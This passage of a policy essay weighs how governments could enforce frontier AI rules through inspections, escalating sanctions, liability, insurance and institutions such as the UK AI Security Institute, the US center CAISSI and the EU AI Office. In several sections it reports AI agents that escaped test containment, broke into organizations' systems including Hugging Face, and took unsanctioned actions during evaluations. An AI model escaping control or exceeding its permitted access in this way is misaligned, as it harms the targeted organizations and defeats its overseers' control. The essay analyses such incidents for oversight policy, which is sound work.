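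Workplace safety fines in the United States are usually small, so fear of a fine may explain only part of the result. Inspectors also tell managers to fix hazards they overlook, such as an unguarded machine. The study can't separate these effects. It also can't show how much the threat of inspection achieves, since workplaces in the comparison group knew they could be inspected too. The whole inspection program may therefore have done more good than the 9.4% suggests.

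The result supports inspecting AI companies regularly even where fines are low, provided the inspectors can recognize a hazard. Selecting companies at random matters less because there are so few frontier developers that an agency could visit them all. It could instead choose at random which model, test or week of records to examine, so that Halden couldn't prepare only those.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest paying for AI oversight with a tax on the industry. A levy of 0.1% on the example company's turnover would raise $40 million a year. A tax can also discourage an activity without anyone having to prove a violation, as long as the government can measure what it taxes. But a tax on computing power would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, so Faivre and Cen are right to treat taxes as a complement to other rules.

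### A ladder of sanctions

Regulators also have to decide how to respond when an inspection finds something wrong. Companies that meant well become defensive and hide their problems if regulators fine every mistake, but companies that don't mean well ignore regulators who only give advice. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed starting with persuasion and escalating only if the company doesn't respond. In its example, the regulator moves from persuasion to warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation. When the company cooperates again, the regulator should return to milder measures.

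Suppose a regulator finds that Halden's safeguards are weak, explains the problem, and gives Halden a month to fix it. If Halden does, no legal action follows. If it stalls, it gets a formal order, then a fine, and eventually a ban on selling the model. Halden has a reason to comply early because each step is harsher than the last. This only works if Halden believes the regulator will go as far as a ban, and if there are enough intermediate steps that the regulator never has to choose between a letter and a ban.

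The European Commission has most of these steps. California has fewer, and depends on the courts for the most severe.

| Step | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue with the developer | Informal contact |
| Demand for information | Formal request, with a fine for misleading answers | Investigative subpoena |
| Examination | Its own evaluation of the model | None under SB 53 |
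| Order to repair | Measures to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | Injunction, if a court grants one |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
| Removal from the market | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Only if a court orders it |

The European steps come mainly from two articles of the AI Act. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request information, and *Article 93* lets it issue the orders. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore needs people who can evaluate frontier models before it can use one of its most useful powers.

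Loss of market access may deter a developer more than the maximum fine. If the example company earns a fifth of its turnover in Europe, it takes in about $22 million a day there, so a 55-day restriction would cost it as much as the $1.2 billion fine. The loss also stops when the company repairs the fault, which gives it a reason to act quickly that a fixed fine doesn't.

But a recall also hurts every hospital and business that has built the model into its work, so officials will hesitate to order one, and the developer knows this. Stopping a new model before customers depend on it is much easier. There is also a limit to what Europe can demand this way, because a developer will leave the market if complying costs more than the developer earns there.

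The main problem with Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder is that it doesn't suit catastrophic risks. It assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other many times and that the first offense is survivable. If a violation could help someone release a virus, the regulator can't start with friendly advice and see what happens. For risks of that size, it makes sense to suspend the AI model's release first and negotiate afterwards.

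### Europe's first cases

The European Commission has so far followed roughly this order. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). When the powers took effect, it also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). One is for companies that build products on another developer's model. These companies may notice a fault before anyone else outside the developer does.

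The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

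The Commission sent one set of questions to the developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work, so it has started to define good practice.

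These letters only began the formal procedure. Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for failing to respond.

In October the Commission requested information about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen publicly named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, drawing on Euronews, adds that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected European companies,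 and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that the answers arrived on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. At that point the Commission had not found either company in violation or fined anyone.

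The EU moved quickly by its standards in planning an investigation within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, but a fine could still be years away. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. On a similar schedule, a decision in this case would come at the end of 2028, long after developers had replaced the models involved. The requests may have an effect sooner, since a developer that has to explain its containment to a regulator will probably review it first.

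### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. The answer could decide the first important case under the Act.

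A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interprets the rules as not applying during testing but becoming applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to let researchers experiment without endangering anyone else. But the safeguards that would have prevented the escape had to be in place beforehand, when on this interpretation the rules didn't apply, so OpenAI could reasonably ask which duty it had broken before its agents escaped.

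Bloomberg's sources described another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. That wording would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies to providers because they have put a model on the market, and that the agents at OpenAI ran mainly on an internal research model. The Commission would have to show that selling one model makes a company responsible for how it develops the next.

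The Act's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and one could argue that a test became that kind of testing when the agents reached the internet. This seems the weakest argument, since the Act uses the phrase for trials that a company plans in order to collect data, and nobody planned these.

The argument from Article 55 seems the best of the three because the duty applies before an accident happens. A court may still disagree, and that doubt already weakens deterrence. If a developer's lawyers see an even chance that the Act covers internal testing, they will halve their estimate of *p*. In the example above, the authorities would then have to catch and punish at least 18% of covered violations instead of 9%. The European legislature could remove the doubt by stating that a provider's duty to contain its models applies from the start of training.

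### California's lawsuit

California's lawsuit against OpenAI was the furthest any US state had taken enforcement against a frontier developer by late November. The state sued under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which avoids SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and its cap on fines. The resulting fine may not be larger, though, because California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once, the total would be at most $200,000, although the state may persuade it to count differently.

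The suit's other demands could therefore matter more. A court could use an injunction to dictate how OpenAI contains its agents, and an order to abate a nuisance makes a company pay to remove the danger. In California such orders can be expensive and very slow. Local governments sued lead paint makers in 2000, won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014, and settled for $305 million in 2019. A developer that expects a similar fight will treat most of the cost as a distant problem.

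### Liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can also sue for compensation. Liability has an advantage over fines because the amount owed rises with the harm, so a legislature doesn't have to guess the right maximum. A court also doesn't need a detailed rule in advance, because it can decide afterwards whether the company took reasonable care. If Halden expects to pay for the damage its model does, it has reason to add safeguards that no regulator has thought of.

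Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explained that liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if the company couldn't pay for the full harm or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Both are likely in an AI catastrophe. Suppose Halden's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if Halden has only $100 billion to lose, its expected liability is $100 million a year, a tenth of the harm. Victims of an engineered epidemic would also struggle to prove which model had helped the person who made the pathogen, or that he couldn't have made it without the model.

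Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way around the first problem. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay for near misses while it still has money. The Hugging Face attack might suit this approach, since the damage was modest but hundreds of agents had escaped control. But the court would have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, which experts disagree widely about. American courts also limit how far punitive damages may exceed the actual harm.

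The EU is making compensation easier for individuals to get. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so corporate victims like Hugging Face have to rely on other law when an AI agent damages their systems.

Insurance could make liability effective earlier. An insurer that would have to pay for Halden's accidents has a reason to inspect Halden's safeguards and charge more if they are weak, and Halden would pay the higher premium every year. But insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and AI catastrophes have no such record. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A rich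 developer can also go without insurance.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) doubt that insurers do much to make their customers safer, even in established markets. An insurer gains little by developing better safety practices if its competitors can copy them, and it can often protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk or capping what it will pay.

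A legislature could make insurance compulsory. US law requires nuclear plants to buy private insurance and all operators to share the cost of an accident that exceeds it, so each has an interest in how safely the others run their reactors. The law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public still bears the largest risks. A similar pool for frontier AI would give Anthropic or Google a financial reason to object when a competitor skimped on safety, and they could recognize a bad safety plan more easily than most insurers. But they could also object just to hold back a rival, so a public body should decide whether an objection is justified.

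## Which institutions could do these jobs?

Someone has to read developers' safety plans, test their models, judge their explanations and order the developers to change course. No existing institution can do all of this. Most people who understand frontier models work outside the institutions that have authority over developers.

Five things matter when judging a candidate institution: expertise, access, legal power, independence and speed. Its staff need enough expertise to notice when testers give up too early, as they did at Halden, the invented company with the virus model. They also need access to unreleased models and internal logs, and the institution needs the legal power to demand that access and order repairs. It must be independent of developers and of politicians who would prefer a different answer. It must also work quickly, because developers replace their models within months.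 Two institutions can cover each other's gaps, but each handover takes time and may lose information, as happened with the unread email to Services Australia.

### Britain's evaluation institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is probably the most capable public evaluator. AISI describes itself as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading models before release, briefs British and allied officials, and has more than £15 million in grants for research on solutions. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has tested more than 30 models, has over 100 technical staff, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

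Developers' documents suggest that this testing finds real problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that its American counterpart found.

AISI has no legal power over the companies it tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. If Halden withheld its virus model, AISI could complain but couldn't demand access. Relying on companies for access also weakens the institute's independence, since it gives AISI a reason not to embarrass them. Its home department also promotes the British AI industry, partly through a Sovereign AI Unit backed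 by up to £500 million. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

There is a decent argument for leaving AISI as it is, because engineers may speak more openly to visiting researchers than to inspectors who could fine them, and good researchers may not want enforcement jobs. Parliament could preserve some of these advantages by letting another body require developers to submit their models, while AISI did the testing. Companies would still become more guarded once a result could lead to an order, but under the present system the company with the most to hide can decline to take part.

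Evaluators can also cause accidents. In July 2026 AISI published an account of agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Anyone who tests dangerous models needs secure facilities and oversight, just as developers do.

### The American counterpart

The US Commerce Department has a similar but much smaller body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with more or less the same role, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and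 the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It assesses both American and foreign models. The same small office also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

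Its budget is tiny for these tasks. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. IFP, an American think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the center to carry out its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan. A draft bill in Congress would authorize $100 million, but a House spending ceiling has limited a more realistic bill to $20 million.

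The center has also lost leaders quickly. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the removal on hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no public reason and named NIST's director as acting head, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

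Its independence also looks weak. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, although NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* had just announced them as an expansion of the center's work. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about the ban the same month. It may not have been total, because the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Still, the center will struggle to reassure the public if the government decides which of its results to publish.

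The weakest point is that nobody has to act on the center's findings. In 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and the center seems to have tested the model only days earlier. But Transformer concluded that the center's findings had little influence on the outcome, which a handful of presidential advisers fought over. The American government therefore had strong legal power and strong expertise inside one department, but didn't connect them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) traces the broader problem to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI statute, which leaves the work to executive policy, existing agencies and the states.

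The White House may be trying to make that connection. In October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. The move would bring the officials closer to the people who decide, but would probably make it harder for them to give unwelcome advice. Trump has also given a new "Super Intelligence Force" 120 days to recommend a federal response, including on how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The center's role could therefore change again in early 2027.

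### Why evaluators are hard to hire

Public bodies struggle to recruit AI researchers, most obviously because they pay less than frontier developers. American law caps most federal salaries at just under $200,000, and in 2025 AISI advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often pay researchers more than $300,000, plus stock that may be worth several times as much. Public bodies can offer other attractions, such as early access to every company's models and a chance to influence policy, and AISI's growth shows that these attract some people.

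Governments also make the problem worse. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* requires American citizenship and attendance in Washington or San Francisco, which excludes many foreign-born researchers. On 30 September 2026, all six teams listed on the page were "not hiring at this time". Burns's removal probably did further damage. The people who know frontier models best have usually worked for a frontier developer. A government can require a waiting period or keep them away from their old employer's models, but if it disqualifies them for having worked there, it will have few experts to choose from.

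### The EU AI Office

The AI Office comes closest to combining knowledge with authority, because it can demand documents, evaluate models and recommend fines or a recall. In 2025 the European Commission listed more than 125 staff there, but that includes people who work on research funding and industrial policy rather than the supervision of frontier models, so the number who could assess Halden's tests is much smaller.

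Expertise matters even more for the Office than for AISI, because some of the Commission's powers depend on its own evaluation of a model. Schwab and colleagues note that the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Until it exists, the Office can hire outside evaluators, but they come from the same small pool that developers use.

The AI Office's independence is also limited because it is part of the Commission, which has to weigh enforcement against trade relations and European competitiveness. Prabhakar and colleagues add that enforcement of the whole AI Act is split between the AI Office, the Commission and national authorities. This split matters less for frontier models, which the Commission supervises alone, but more when a fault in a model first shows up in a hospital's software and a national authority hears of it before the Commission does.

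### States, courts, auditors and standards bodies

State attorneys general have broad legal powers but little technical expertise. California's attorney general can subpoena OpenAI and sue it, but the state employs no team that could repeat OpenAI's tests. The state's Office of Emergency Services, whose expertise is in fires and earthquakes, now has to judge incident reports about AI agents. An elected attorney general is fairly independent of the companies, but voters and plans to run for governor can influence their decisions.

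New York has tried to fill this gap by pairing its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) with an evaluation center at a university. A university can hire on academic terms and draw on graduate students, and its researchers can more easily publish a result that embarrasses the state. But computer science departments often depend on AI companies for grants and computing credits, and the center should disclose any such support. The center will also have limited use if developers can decide whether to give it a model before release.

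Courts are independent and can force companies to hand over evidence, but they act late and know little about the technology. One early case concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts how the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the program as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The company kept its method a trade secret, so the court couldn't verify it and required written warnings instead. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that predicts about as well as untrained volunteers. A court would find it much harder to judge whether a frontier developer's containment was adequate, even with expert witnesses and full access to the files.

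Private auditors have expertise and can work quickly. But they get access only by contract, they can't order repairs, and their independence is doubtful as long as developers choose and pay them.

Standards bodies could turn good practice into requirements that an auditor can check. But they are slow, usually taking about three years to produce an international standard, and much of their expertise comes from companies that will have to follow the result. Schwab and colleagues found that Europe still had no harmonized standard for general-purpose models in July 2026. Following such a standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, which the EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't provide. The code also binds only the companies that sign it.

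### Testing without authority in twenty jurisdictions

Other governments have mostly followed the British pattern. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that matter in AI governance but host no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original legal texts rather than summaries, and split them into individual provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

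They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. On evaluation the share is lower still, at six provisions out of 136. Four of the six impose an actual evaluation or check on someone, and two of those reach the company that built the model. One is in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a developer in this way, which doesn't fit its own count.)

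Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions (66%) provide for self-assessment by developers and users of AI, and thirty allow an independent third party. Some offer a choice and are counted in both groups. The provisions rarely define a passing result. Tests of how much a model helps a user do something dangerous appear only twice, though this is what a regulator would most want to know about Halden.

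Governments have built a good deal of testing capacity of their own. Twenty-three provisions set up institutes, toolkits or standards programs but impose no requirements. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

It may be sensible to build expertise first and create duties later. Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles also depends on regulators learning quickly. But funding an institute is politically easier than imposing a duty on powerful companies, so a government can do the first without going on to do the second. AISI was almost three years old when the mapping ended and still had no statutory mandate.

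The mapping covers texts rather than behavior, which probably makes some countries look weaker than they are. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The framework also draws partly on the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well on it. Because the researchers chose the sample deliberately, the percentages don't describe the world as a whole.

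A country without an AI law can act quickly through its financial supervisor's guidance. Banks take this guidance seriously even though it isn't law, because they know the supervisor will ask about it at the next meeting. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, tells the firms it supervises to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. However, the supervisor has no authority over the company that trained the model.

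### A licensing agency

Several people have proposed creating new institutions instead of improving existing ones. The best-known idea is an agency that must approve a frontier model before its developer may release it, just as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve drugs. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023.

Supporters of licensing want to move the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. A regulator that relies on fines has to discover a violation and prove it while the company is earning money. Under licensing, Halden earns nothing from its model until it has persuaded the agency that the safeguards work. It therefore has a reason to run good tests and hand over the results, and the size of the fine matters much less. An unlicensed launch would also be easy to notice.

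*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI could be regulated like drugs. Under "approval regulation", the government requires certain experiments and bases permission at least partly on the results. The paper concludes that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly for four reasons. A drug is a fixed substance, but an AI product is hard to define because developers keep retraining the model and connecting it to new tools. Drug trials look for known kinds of harm, but nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms from AI. Risks can spread from one system or user to others, so testing one product in isolation may miss them. And many companies share responsibility for how an AI system finally behaves.

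The FDA may have a partial solution to the problem of the changing product. It already lets makers of AI medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates for approval in advance. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorized AI devices by early 2025 and rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's rating. Most of the devices were narrow programs, 76% of them for radiology, and none used generative AI. A plan for updating a program that reads X-rays is much easier to assess than a plan for updating a model that writes software and browses the web.

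Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A drug company needs the FDA's clearance before it first tries a new drug on people, and an AI agency could similarly require containment plans before the riskiest training and tests begin.

Uncertainty about harm is the harder problem. If the agency doesn't know which test result predicts a catastrophe, it will either approve almost everything or delay models for reasons it can't explain. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter regulation and better testing methods to teach governments what an approval system would need. On that view, a country should start with compulsory evaluations and add a veto for particular dangers once the tests for them are good enough. Reviews would also have to be much faster than the FDA's, which usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months.

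### A market for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) observe that governments lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in the market they propose.

In their design, the government sets a goal, such as keeping the risk of a certain kind of accident below some level. It then licenses private regulators, and every developer must buy regulation from one of them. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator also invents the methods and writes the detailed requirements. It competes with other regulators on quality and price, so it has a reason to invest in new ways of monitoring models, and it can pay salaries that a government can't. The government checks whether each regulator achieves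 the goal and withdraws the license of any that fails. England has a limited version of this for legal services, where a public board oversees several approved regulators and some law firms can choose between them.

Halden might pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing to prevent this. A private regulator that competes by being lax will miss the government's targets and lose its license, and with it all its business. Officials also find it easier to supervise a few regulators than to understand every developer's engineering.

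That answer works for frequent, visible harm, such as fraud or biased lending decisions, where a lax regulator's clients would soon show worse results. It works badly for catastrophes, because a lenient private regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster, and their records would look identical. The government would then need the expertise to judge their methods, but the market was created because the government lacked that expertise. The market would also be very small. If three private regulators shared five developers, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and withdrawing one regulator's license could leave a near-monopoly.

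American legislators have borrowed parts of the idea, including in the early version of SB 813, California's credential law. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISSI license and oversee private auditors. According to Transformer, every frontier company would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### A public evaluator with powers of access

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to decide who should examine advanced AI. It argues that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. It suggests that private auditors under public oversight could audit governance and security and run black-box tests,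 in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The public body would need extensive access to models and facilities, and it should grow with the industry's size and risk. Stein and coauthors suggest that the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and life sciences. If an evaluator had 300 staff and each cost $400,000 a year, including computing and office space, the total would be $120 million a year, eight times the American center's 2026 budget. A 0.1% levy on the turnover of three companies that each turn over $40 billion a year would pay for it.

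CAISSI's recent history is the best argument against this design. A government can silence its evaluator, cut off its funding or dismiss its director for having worked at a company the government dislikes. If a country relies on one public evaluator and that evaluator fails, nobody else outside the companies will have examined the models' internals. Copies of several companies' unreleased models would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

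Supporters can answer that most of these failures have legal remedies. A statute could give the director a fixed term, fund the body from the levy instead of a yearly appropriation, and require it to publish its results after a set delay. It could also leave the models on the developers' computers and have the body's staff go there. Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, roughly similar protections. These make interference slower and more visible, though a determined government can still get around them. Private auditors who check some of the same facts would provide a second source if the public body stopped reporting.

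The public evaluator requires less of governments than the other two designs. Licensing needs a definition of acceptable risk for every model, and a regulatory market needs a measurable outcome. The public evaluator requires neither, and it builds the expertise that both would need. By itself, though, it would repeat the pattern of testing without authority, so its results have to go to a regulator that is obliged to respond.

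### Could an atomic agency for AI work?

The authority of all these institutions ends at a border, so people have often suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. The comparison is useful because the IAEA relies so heavily on physical checks.

Inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material much as a warehouse does. For each plant and period they calculate

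material unaccounted for = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

where *B* is the amount at the beginning, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped and *E* is what inspectors find at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, then 8 kg are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and cloth swipes can pick up traces of uranium that a country enriched in secret.

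Even nuclear inspections have limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at the same site where inspectors regularly checked its declared material. The International Atomic Energy Agency then obtained broader rights to look for undeclared activity in countries that agreed to them.

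Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines that are hard to hide. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40% of this capacity. Reaching the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the American state laws in three months would then take about 32,000 chips, few enough for an inspector to count.

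A count of chips wouldn't show what they had been used for. Training doesn't use them up, and a chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used to train a harmless model. A company could also spread training over several sites, or train an equally capable model with fewer operations as methods improve. Checking how a country uses its chips requires verification tools that are still under development.

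Nuclear accounting has no equivalent of a finished model. If a thief copies Halden's model, Halden still has it. The company began the year with one model, received and shipped none, and ends with one, so the formula gives zero despite the theft. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a wallet. There is also no agreed dangerous amount of AI comparable to 8 kg of plutonium.

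The IAEA is also a poor political model for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers accept them voluntarily and only at sites they offer. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect the twenty middle powers and largely exempt the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. The IAEA also can't punish violations itself, so its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

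Defenders of the comparison can reply that the IAEA was also weak at first and gained powers as governments saw what it had missed. An AI agency could likewise start by counting chips and comparing test methods, and take on more when verification improves. Evaluation institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could give countries without a frontier developer access to expertise they can't build alone. But the network has no inspectors or right to enter a data center.

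### How the candidates compare

The most promising arrangement pairs a well-funded public evaluator that has a legal right to see unreleased models with a regulator that must respond to its findings. Private auditors would check the factual claims, and courts would remain available if the regulator failed to act. The EU already has the legal part of this arrangement, and Britain has much of the technical part. The ratings below are rough judgments, and those in the last four rows apply only if governments build these institutions competently.

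| Institution | Expertise | Access | Legal power | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | High | By agreement | None | Medium | High |
| US center (CAISSI) | High, but very few staff | By agreement | None | Low | High |
| EU AI Office | Medium, growing | Can demand it | High | Medium | Medium |
| State offices and attorneys general | Low | Reports and subpoenas | Medium | Medium | Low |
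| Standards bodies | High, largely from industry | Low | None unless a law adopts the standard | Low | Low |
| Private auditors | High | By contract | None | Low while developers choose them | High |
| Courts | Low | High once a case begins | High | High | Very low |
| Licensing agency | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Licensed private regulators | High | High | Medium, through the license | Low | High |
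| Public evaluator with powers of access | High | High | Access only | Medium, higher with a fixed term and a levy | High |
| International agency on the atomic model | Medium | Only what countries accept | Can report violations | Medium | Low |

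## Can regulation survive lobbying, changes of government and competition between countries?

A regulator with expert staff and strong legal powers can become useless within a few years. Companies can persuade legislators to weaken its rules, a new government can replace its leaders, and other countries can use laxer rules to attract the companies it regulates.

### How an industry captures its regulator

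*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. Suppose a lax rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and saves five companies $60 million each. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator over a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler found, for example, that in the 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads had little to fear from trucks because rail routes were long.

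Stigler mainly had in mind regulation that is too strict, such as licenses that keep newcomers out so that established firms can charge more. People who study AI policy worry more about weak rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts a policy as a result of capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By that definition, a company's support for a law is not enough to show capture.

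Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means steering the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and selective release of information in 9.

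Most of the experts who discussed outcomes feared weak rules or none at all. Only three suggested that companies might use regulation to shut out competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense when a training run already costs billions. Most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and accuse governments of complicity.

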